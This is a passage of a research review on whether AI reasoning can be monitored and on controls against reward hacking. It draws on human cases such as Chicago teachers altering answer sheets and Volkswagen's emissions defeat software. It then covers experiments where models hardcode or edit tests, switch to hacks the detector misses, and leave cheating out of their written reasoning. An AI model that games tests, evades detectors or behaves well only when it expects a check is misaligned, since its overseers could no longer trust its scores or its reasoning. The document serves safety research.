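Even a better monitor can't help if the written reasoning lacks the information it needs, so it matters what keeps that information there. *Monitorability Is Trainable* treats written reasoning as a representation, meaning something a network learns to produce because it helps with a task. Here, the task is to produce an output that earns a high reward. A monitor then uses the same text for a different task, predicting a property of that output.

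Machine-learning researchers call this kind of reuse "transfer", and it often works unevenly. In Zamir and colleagues' 2018 comparison of 26 visual tasks, a representation learned for one task could be much more useful for some tasks than for others. Its usefulness depended on whether it had kept the necessary information in a form that a simple network could use.

The digit-sum hack shows why the same thing can happen with reasoning. To write the hardcoded program, the model needs only the two test answers, 3 for 12 and 8 for 305. The sentence "this will fail on other numbers" is very useful to a monitor, but the program passes its tests without it, so ordinary training does nothing to preserve that sentence.

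Ordinary training doesn't necessarily remove the sentence either. Behaviours that get the same reward tend to stay about as common as they were, and Korbak and colleagues point out that models start with a strong tendency, learned from human text, to use words roughly as people do. But even a small incentive to leave the sentence out can lead the model to drop it. A penalty on long reasoning is enough, because the sentence adds length without increasing the reward.

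This view helps explain why monitoring works well in some settings and badly in others. But it gives no numbers, so a developer can't use it to predict how much information a particular training run will destroy. It also suggests rewarding informative reasoning directly, which the paper later tests.

### Necessary and habitual reasoning

Written reasoning is a more reliable basis for a monitor when the model can't do the task without it, because the model will lose reward if it stops writing out its steps. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a mere propensity to do so. A model that writes out its steps only from habit can stop without losing reward, and a length penalty or an awareness of monitoring might be enough to make it stop.

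A simple way to check whether a model needs its written reasoning is to make it answer immediately. Anwar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, this way. On basic Python problems, it solved 68.4% at the first attempt without written reasoning and 69.4% with it, so the reasoning made little difference there. On 100 hard mathematics problems, it solved 16% within four attempts without reasoning and 34% with it.

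Written reasoning can be necessary because of how most language models work. They use an architecture called the Transformer, which produces each token (a word or part of a word) by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't flow back down the stack, so if a later step needs a result from the top layer, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text.

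Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much a model can do between one readable token and the next. Their metric, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of simple operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding four numbers has a depth of two. The first step adds the numbers in two pairs, and the second adds the two sums.

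The calculated upper limits on unwritten serial reasoning are 4,490 steps for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high, so making a standard Transformer bigger increases its capacity for this reasoning quite slowly. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

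Other architectures could increase this depth much faster. If a model carries a hidden state from one token to the next without turning it into text, the depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. The depth can also depend on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines its text over several passes. Its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate text counts as unreadable, but 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

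Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for such cases. Roughly, text counts as readable if the model learned what its tokens mean from human-understandable data, and nobody has since added new kinds of token or redesigned the model to use the old ones as a code. Developers can apply this rule before training starts, so it can help them decide what to build. However, the resulting measure doesn't account for ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the reasoning illegible in practice. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

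Depth also sets only an upper limit on what a model could do without writing. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet the company reports that newer models do more without written reasoning, so models seem to be getting better at using the depth they have. As they improve, fewer tasks will require them to write anything down.

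### When necessary reasoning still omits the influence

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach its answer. The information-theoretic account supports only part of this claim, because necessary reasoning must be informative about the output, but that information may be unrelated to the property the monitor is meant to detect.

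Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found this kind of failure in a medical task (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026). They asked Qwen3-8B, another small open-weight model, to choose among ten thyroid conditions based on descriptions of patients. To ensure reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. They then removed one detail at a time from the description and sampled many new answers. For example, if a model is right 50% of the time with a detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

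By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either as a reason.

One possible explanation is that the model reasoned without these details and considered them only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without a detail and added the detail after the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The details must therefore have had most of their influence by biasing the reasoning, even though they didn't appear in it as reasons.

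The result shows that a model's reasoning can omit a cheat even when that reasoning is necessary for the task. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a frontier model, because the task was harmless and the models were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues suggest looking at whether the misbehaviour itself needs reasoning. A model might need a long chain of thought to understand a hard programming task and realise that it can't solve it, but then hardcode the tests without further planning. A more complicated hack might itself need many consecutive steps of reasoning.

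They expect monitoring to work in the complicated case, as long as nothing trains the model to hide its reasoning and the model has little control over what it writes there. Monitorability was almost perfect in earlier experiments that probably met this condition, but nobody has yet established how long the planning has to be. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably require difficult reasoning. But they leave the question open and note that some dangerous actions will need very little reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

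## Evidence from schools, hospitals and regulated firms

Schools, hospitals and companies have worked under targeted controls for much longer than AI models have. In a few cases, researchers or investigators compared the measured result with the real one. Some of these controls failed badly, while others worked well for years.

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Every May in the 1990s, pupils in Chicago's public schools sat a multiple-choice test in reading and mathematics. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and a school that didn't improve could lose all its staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. School staff collected the answer sheets and erased stray pencil marks before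 sending them off, so they could easily change the answers.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt searched answer sheets from 1993 to 2000 for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, because the pupils hadn't learned the material. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. Honest classes sometimes show one sign, but rarely both. Jacob and Levitt used the excess of classes with both to estimate that staff cheated in 4–5% of classes each year.

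Cheating rose where the new rules put staff under pressure. In classes well below average, each of the two policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by about half a percentage point, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes well above average showed no significant change. The district didn't replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years, so the threat of replacement was enough to increase cheating. Classes that combined two grades were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating, which would have taken more effort there because each grade had different correct answers.

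In 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table shows the gain in reading scores since the previous year, as measured by each test. The typical gain across the district was 14.3 points.

| Classes | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
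| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The retest was a held-out check, and it separated cheating from good teaching, which the official scores alone could not do.

The detection method was much weaker against moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrects six answers for half the class. Their method caught this less than 60% of the time when the corrections were consecutive, and 34% when they were scattered. The real teachers didn't know about the method, but any who had learned of it could have scattered their changes with little extra effort.

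### Hospitals that met their waiting targets

In 2001 England's National Health Service began publishing annual star ratings for its local organisations, called trusts. Managers of trusts that missed their targets risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with what auditors and inspectors found.

The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

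Some of this improvement existed only on paper. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the trusts had "corrected" their response times. Some trusts' records showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

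One hospital met its waiting target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident reports show that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. This was the most harmful case, but the hospital falsified nothing, so an audit of its waiting times would have found them accurate.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody audited the data systematically. The health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, Bevan's university, has no doubt that the system worked and that waiting times fell sharply. In the 2002/03 patient survey, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. Two years later 77% said so, when the official figure was 96%. Although patients may misremember how long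 they waited, the surveys suggest that waiting times did improve, but by less than the official figures showed.

Bevan and Hood also doubt that a detector built from old records would keep working once people knew about it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical records, would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion, so he would probably have stayed below any threshold he knew about. This can't be tested, but it is consistent with the Lucas critique.

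### Cars that recognised the emissions test

The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to a model that behaves well only when monitored. US regulators measured nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars by running them on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had written software to recognise that sequence. The cars met the limit during tests, but on the road the software weakened the emissions controls, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

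Managers chose this route because they didn't think they could build a diesel that both met the new limits and sold well. The company's larger engines, for example, cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and using enough of it on the road would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent servicing.

Volkswagen also improved the software. In 2012 engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also added the angle of the steering wheel as a clue, because cars aren't steered during tests on rollers. The regulators' violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists other clues, including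 vehicle speed, barometric pressure and how long the engine had been running.

The cars were clean while on the rollers, so repeating the official test more often or more accurately wouldn't have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road, where two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen then spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency responded by adding evaluations to look for software that cheats emissions tests.

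### Cameras that got teachers to school

Targeted monitoring can also work well. Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, India, ran village schools with one teacher each, and on a typical day 44% of the teachers were absent. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports a randomised trial, begun in 2003, that compared 57 schools that received a camera with 56 that did not.

A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera stamped each picture with the date and time, and seals would have revealed any tampering with the clock. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 for every day they worked beyond the tenth. Teachers without cameras earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

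A separate team visited every school once a month without warning and didn't share its findings with Seva Mandir, so the visits didn't affect anyone's pay. Over 30 months, the team found 21% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42% in the others.

The visits also provided a check on the cameras, and the two agreed on 80% of the 1,337 days with data from both. The more common error was to deny teachers credit wrongly. On 13% of the days the school was open but the photographs didn't qualify, often because they were taken too close together. On the other 7% the photographs qualified but the visitor found the school closed. In just over half of those cases, the teacher had left in the middle of the day and come back for the second picture.

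Attendance is only a proxy for teaching, since teachers can turn up and do nothing, but here higher attendance did lead to more teaching. On surprise visits, teachers who were present in the camera schools were as likely to be teaching as those present in the other schools. Pupils in the camera schools received about 30% more days of instruction and scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, a moderate gain. Teaching seems to have taken little extra effort once teachers were in the classroom.

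The bonus clearly influenced attendance. Teachers who had worked too few days to earn it one month became more likely to attend when the count restarted. The effect shrank but was still present four years after the programme began, when attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others.

### Auditors who stopped shading their reports

Sometimes a safety control fails because the monitor itself is unreliable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. A factory could switch auditors if it disliked the results, and many audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements. Auditors could work for the same factory for at most three consecutive years and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, but these and other rules didn't prevent corruption. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues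 (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

In a two-year trial of 473 factories, researchers assigned auditors at random to half of them and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

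False reports of compliance fell by 80%. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from accurate reports. The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### What differed

The table compares the five cases.

| Control | Could people fake the result? | Did honest work pay? | Was there a separate check? |
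|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago tests | Easily, because staff handled the answer sheets | Uncertain in weak schools | Only the 2002 retest |
| English waiting targets | Often, because trusts recorded their own times | Partly, but other care could suffer | A few irregular audits and surveys |
| Volkswagen's emissions test | Not the reading, but software could recognise the test | No, it would have cost sales | None until the road study |
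| Cameras in Rajasthan | With difficulty | Yes, 50 rupees a day | Monthly surprise visits |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | At the risk of a repeat measurement | Yes, for the auditors | Repeat measurements and a final survey |

In both successful cases, the result was harder to fake, honest work was rewarded, and there was a separate check. Because these features occurred together, we can't tell which mattered most. The sample is also biased, because researchers can study evasion only when somebody discovers it, and a control that people evade without being detected looks like a success.

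The attendance record in Rajasthan was hard to fake partly because a teacher had to do most of the honest work to produce it. Eight children had to be present twice, five hours apart, and a teacher who had arranged that had little reason not to teach. The emissions test had no such link to ordinary driving, so a car could pass it and then pollute on the road.

The repeat measurements in Gujarat were part of the control, because auditors knew about them and later lost money if they failed them. The surprise visits in Rajasthan had no consequences for teachers, so they gave better evidence of whether the cameras were working. The final survey in Gujarat served the same purpose.

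### From people to training

The incentives in these cases carry over to AI training more directly than the psychology does. A teacher who alters answers and a model that hardcodes them both earn a high score without doing the intended work. Something similar to the Volkswagen case can also happen without fraud. If a developer penalises cheating only on tasks that are easy to recognise as tests, training directly discourages cheating only on those tasks. The model may become honest everywhere, but it could equally learn to be honest only when a task looks like a test.

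Volkswagen needed a plan to reach that result. Its engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, some of them objected, and supervisors had to approve it. The engineers also left emails that investigators could find. Training can produce a similar pattern without anyone planning it, so there may be no plan to find and nobody to report it. The engineers could, however, design a strategy that a model in training would almost never try by chance, although this advantage matters less as models get better at working out such strategies themselves.

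Punishment also affects people and training algorithms differently. An auditor who hears that one measurement in five will be repeated can become honest before the first repeat visit, but a training algorithm responds only to the scores it receives. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that honest work earns 0.5 points on average and a hidden hack earns 1. If inspection covers a random fifth of attempts and catches every hack in them, cancelling the reward for those hacks still leaves hacking with an average of 0.8 points. Honest work scores better only if the total deduction for each caught hack exceeds 2.5 points.

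This contrast is weaker for models that can recognise tests, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Such a model may respond to expecting a check without further training, much as people do. It may also behave well only when it expects one.

Many people behave honestly even when they could gain by cheating. Most Chicago classes showed no sign of cheating, and Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that suspended its own transplant programme after a run of bad results. A model may also start with a tendency toward honesty, but training acts directly on that tendency and can erode it if dishonest attempts keep scoring higher. Training also has many more chances to do this, since a single run can score millions of attempts, while Chicago's teachers faced one official test a year. The modest rise in cheating in Chicago is therefore a poor guide to how much a model might cheat under the same incentives.

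Developers have a big advantage over regulators because they can train a second copy of a model without the control. Bevan and Hood had to compare England with its neighbours because nobody could rerun the history of the English health service without star ratings.

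## Experiments that penalise or patch reward hacking

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model with and without a control on reward hacking. They chose tasks that no program can score, such as counselling a patient or writing a story. The reward comes instead from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2022 that training against an imperfect reward model first improves and then reduces true quality, as measured by a second reward model.

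Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, for 200 steps on each task. They estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, on which another language model graded the work. When they trained with the reward model alone, the counselling grade peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6, then fell to an average of 3.39 near the end of training, while the reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

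### Retraining a reward model on its known exploits

One remedy is to train the reward model to penalise such habits. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling, using a list of 20 behaviours that the model had exploited in an earlier run, such as asking several questions at once. Each new training pair had two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply showed none of the listed behaviours and scored highly on the original reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

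The model also hacked the new reward model. As before, its benchmark grade rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, but most of the exploits were new. Many of the old ones had padded the replies, while one of the new ones was to end a conversation with just "Night." A few old exploits also came back, including the stacked questions.

The reward model's usual accuracy test did not detect this. The original reward model picked the human-preferred reply 78.48% of the time, and the retrained one did so 78.61% of the time. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, a good average can hide large errors among the top scorers. The way Baldo and colleagues built the pairs may also have contributed. Every preferred reply already had a high score from the old reward model, so the new pairs could pass on any flaw that wasn't on the list.

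Retraining the reward model can still reduce reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search for exploits, then retrained the reward model on what it found. In a programming task, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after it, and 32.3% with the retrained reward model. The rates for sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, were 34.1%, 67.6% and 43.1%. Retraining removed almost three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy but less than half of the increase in gaming.

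Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". They instead use a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and cuts the reward for suspicious answers. This reduced gaming to 18.4%, which they attribute to checking answers continuously during training. But they froze both the network and the retrained reward model during the final training, so neither adapted as the policy changed. More likely, the network did better because the activations contain information that the reward model's score leaves out. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones and exploits nearly the same average score (0.91 and 0.89), while the network gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

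### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and updates a list of penalties while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty to the list each time, written as a short description of the habit. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list. The reward becomes

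reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

Suppose opening with "Okay" raises a reply's score by 0.3. Once the list of penalties covers this habit, it lowers the score by 0.2 overall, so training starts to make it rarer. The system drops a penalty when no answer in a training step triggers it, and can restore it later.

| Task | Control | Best benchmark grade | Average near the end |
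|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling (1 to 6) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing (0 to 100) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The averages near the end of a run are a better guide than its best grade, which may be partly luck. The model that graded the counselling also wrote the penalties, which could have favoured Dynalize. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations, and the gap at the end was at least as large with both. Dynalize also did better than the reward model alone after they retrained the reward model.

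The method slowed the decline, but quality still slipped a little after its peak, and the most common bad habits persisted at low rates. Dynalize can't penalise a habit until it has appeared in answers to at least two of the prompts in a sample. The "Okay" habit, for instance, spread just as it had without the control until a penalty covered it. Dynalize might never penalise a rare but serious exploit. The counselling result comes from one run of each kind, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the dataset is private and the reward model is proprietary.

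### Patching the wording of a rule

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) also responded to exploits as they appeared, but did so by adding rules that the model had to follow. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring scheme, then proposed a plan. Another language model worked out what the plan would achieve and scored it. After each round, the system patched every successful exploit by adding a rule to the prompt that forbade it, and any plan that broke one of these added rules earned no reward.

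In the standard ten-round runs, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. In the simulation of US pharmaceutical patents, the first patch limited the use of repeated 30-month delays to keep cheaper competitors off the market. Later patches limited settlements in which a company pays a competitor to wait. After each patch, the model found another way to get the same benefit.

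Liu and colleagues extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each, and the totals kept growing throughout. Many patches described an exploit's visible form without addressing its mechanism, so later plans followed the patch's wording but worked in much the same way. The scoring scheme never changed, so the incentive to use the exploit remained.

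The patches did lower the scores that exploits received. In most of the simulations, the best scores peaked early and then declined, and in four of the five, no plan passed in the final round. The exploits remained mainly in plans that scored poorly.

Bigger penalties didn't solve the problem either. The scoring schemes already deducted points for bad outcomes, such as losing an account. When Liu and colleagues made these deductions 20 times larger, the model took longer to find its first exploit but still found most of the historical loopholes. A deduction of any size has no effect on a plan that never triggers it. Liu and colleagues also tried several changes to the training itself on three of the simulations. The best change reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%, but some settings increased it, so part of that drop may be noise.

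These results depend on a simulator and on a language model's judgement of which plans match which loopholes, although human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 judgements. The model may also have already known many of the loopholes, since they are on public record. Sampling many plans from the untrained model found 54% of the loopholes. Liu and colleagues say their findings on defences should be "read narrowly", and they didn't test human review or formal checking of the rules.

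### A detector that covers every hack

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where a program can recognise every hack, whereas nobody could list in advance everything that would count as a hack in counselling or patent law. The task is to combine the given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, the answer is 3 × 7 + 5.

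The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and returns both. It earns the reward if its answer passes the test it has returned, so it can cheat by changing the test or the puzzle. The researchers also check each answer against the original puzzle, but this check doesn't affect the reward. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the returned test but fails this check.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when Khalifa and colleagues trained them on the puzzles directly. They then added a stage before this training, in which the models imitated 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't learned to hack from direct training, but it hacked 96% of the time after the imitation stage and reinforcement learning.

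Khalifa and colleagues tested several controls on this model. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 points for each hack all kept hacking below 20%, while the share of puzzles that the model really solved continued to improve. Instructions in the prompt not to touch the test also suppressed hacking, but they badly hurt performance. The share of puzzles solved settled near 40% with the milder wording and fell to zero with the stricter wording.

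The size of the penalty matters here because a penalised hack still earns more than an honest failure. With a penalty of 0.25, a hack earns 0.75, so honest work earns more on average only on puzzles that the model solves more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold falls to 25%. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better, and it may explain why some hacking remained.

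The benefit carried over to ordinary programming tasks. As the penalty increased, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. These figures are less exact because they rely on a language model to identify cheating.

In the puzzle task, a hack always involves editing something other than the answer, so a program that compares the files before and after will catch every hack. Few real tasks can be checked this reliably. For example, a programmer may have good reasons to edit a test. Khalifa and colleagues also acknowledge that their environment includes only obvious, single-step hacks.

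### The same task with a partial detector

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same environment with a detector that covers only one kind of hack, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. It misses cases where the model deletes the rule about using each number once, which would allow 7 + 7 + 7 + 5, or swaps in an easier puzzle.

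Their model, Qwen3-8B, had been through a similar imitation stage and rarely hacked before reinforcement learning, replacing the test in 2.0% of attempts and deleting the rule in 1.6%. Without a penalty, it came to replace the test in most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, because the detector missed rule deletion and so the model was never penalised for it. Anyone relying on the detector would see no hacks and, as Ward and colleagues put it, "might incorrectly conclude that this policy is hack-free".

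This closely resembles the earlier example of visible and hidden cheating. The undetected hack was at first almost as common as the detected one, but it spread only when the penalty stopped the detected hack from increasing reward.

Testing the detector in advance could have given false confidence. Khalifa and colleagues found that nearly all the hacks by their unpenalised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the test with one that accepts anything. A detector for this one trick would have caught nearly every hack by that model. As the Lucas critique suggests, it would still have failed once a penalty made other hacks more rewarding by comparison.

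Ward and colleagues saw the same pattern in six much simpler environments with a very small model, SmolLM2-135M. In one, the model answered questions and earned a small bonus for using any of four emphatic words. The detector recognised only "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and when the model was penalised for using those, it learned to use the fourth word, "indeed".

Their alternative, called GRAFT, uses the same partial detector without changing the reward. It adds two small sets of neurons to the model. Unflagged attempts train both sets, but flagged attempts train only one, which the developers delete after training. Flagged hacks keep their full reward during training, so the model gains no extra reward by evading the detector. In the puzzle task, the undetected hacks never spread, and hacking of all kinds was close to zero after the deletion. On a version of the task where hacking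 was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training.

GRAFT can fail if what the deleted neurons learn from detected hacks doesn't apply to undetected ones, and it often does worse on the intended task than a penalty does. Ward and colleagues also chose environments where they knew penalties fail. Their 26% figure shows that a partial detector can produce this outcome, but they didn't measure how often it happens in practice.

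### Filtering the training examples

A developer can also remove hacks from the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the o4-mini solutions, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any control they tried. The developer needs to know which solutions are correct, but has to check them only once.

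A filter that misses some hacks may achieve much less. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time whether that share was 5%, 10% or 20%, and a lower share only delayed the rise. But Qwen2.5-3B hacked only about 19% of the time when the share was 5%, and around half the time at the higher shares.

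Ward and colleagues tested a weak filter on longer programming tasks. Half of their training examples contained hacks, but the labels identified only a fifth of those examples. Removing the labelled examples left a dataset in which 44% of examples still contained hacks. Qwen3-32B hacked on more than roughly 5% of the test tasks after training on this dataset, and on less than that after training on fully clean data. The comparison used only one run of each kind on 99 tasks, so the difference is uncertain.

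### Covering the hack or repairing the reward

Success depended on whether the control covered the whole failure or only its known forms, and on whether anyone fixed the flaw in the reward.

| Control | Did it cover every form of the hack? | Did it repair the reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reward model (Baldo and colleagues) | No, only listed behaviours | In part | Hacking returned, mostly in new forms |
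| Evolving penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | No, but the list grew | No | Quality stayed higher and fell less |
| Patches to the rules (Liu and colleagues) | No, mostly the visible wording | No | New variants appeared for 100 rounds but scored less |
| Penalties for any hack (Khalifa and colleagues) | Yes | No | Hacking stayed below 20% |
| Penalties for one kind of hack (Ward and colleagues) | No | No | Undetected hacks in about 26% of attempts |

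The two penalty experiments on the number puzzle give the clearest comparison. Neither repaired the reward, since the model could still edit its own test, but with complete coverage it gained much less from exploiting that flaw. The comparison is imperfect because the models and training details differed. But within Ward and colleagues' experiment, the model switched to an undetected hack, which is strong evidence that coverage mattered.

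Covering every hack isn't always necessary, because a hack that the model never finds, or that earns less reward than honest work, won't spread. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that models in a programming task learned to evade highly accurate detectors by exploiting their systematic errors. But better-designed detectors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in two other tasks, medical chat and writing biographies. Neither task allows a detector as exact as a file comparison. The earlier calculation with easier tasks suggested that including easier problems in training could also reduce hacking.

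All these controls looked for the hack in the model's answers and code, not in its written reasoning.

### Repairing the scoring program

A complete repair would remove the need for a detector. In the number puzzle, the developer could run the original test instead of the copy that the model returns, which is a basic way to isolate scoring from the model. Larger tasks are harder to repair because their scoring programs have many weaknesses.

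*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, without seeing the scoring code. Its remedy is to have one model attack the scoring program while another repairs it. Each repair blocks one exploit, and the attacker then finds new ones.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 tasks and found exploits in 22% of them, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. The models in the audit were told to look for exploits, so these figures measure how many tasks are vulnerable, and models may hack them much less often in normal use. The paper also concludes that developers need to search for exploits again after every repair.

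This cycle resembles Liu and colleagues' patching, but the repairs change the program that computes the score. An exploit that a repair blocks therefore no longer raises the score, however the model describes it.

Repairs can introduce new faults. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model wrote extra tests to block exploits in programming tasks, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. Developers can catch this fault by running each new test on a solution they know is correct. Otherwise, the new tests may fail more honest work and so encourage the cheating they were meant to prevent, as faulty tests seem to have done in Gabor and colleagues' experiment.

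## Experiments that put a monitor into training

The penalties in the previous experiments depended on answers and code. When a penalty depends on the written reasoning instead, training can change the text that the monitor reads. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites work published in 2025 which found that penalising suspicious reasoning can remove the signs of cheating faster than it removes the cheating itself. Later experiments measured how much monitoring a developer can lose this way. They also found that monitors can miss most hacks even when nobody scores the reasoning.

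### Three tasks with and without the penalty

Anwar and colleagues trained copies of the same model with and without a monitor in the reward. Two of their three tasks were the Python and mathematics problems described earlier. In the third, the model translates a mathematical statement from English into Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks that a statement is well formed. The task reward depends only on whether the translation compiles, so the model can earn it with a trivial statement that leaves out the mathematics. A separate language model judges whether each translation is faithful, but its verdict doesn't affect the reward.

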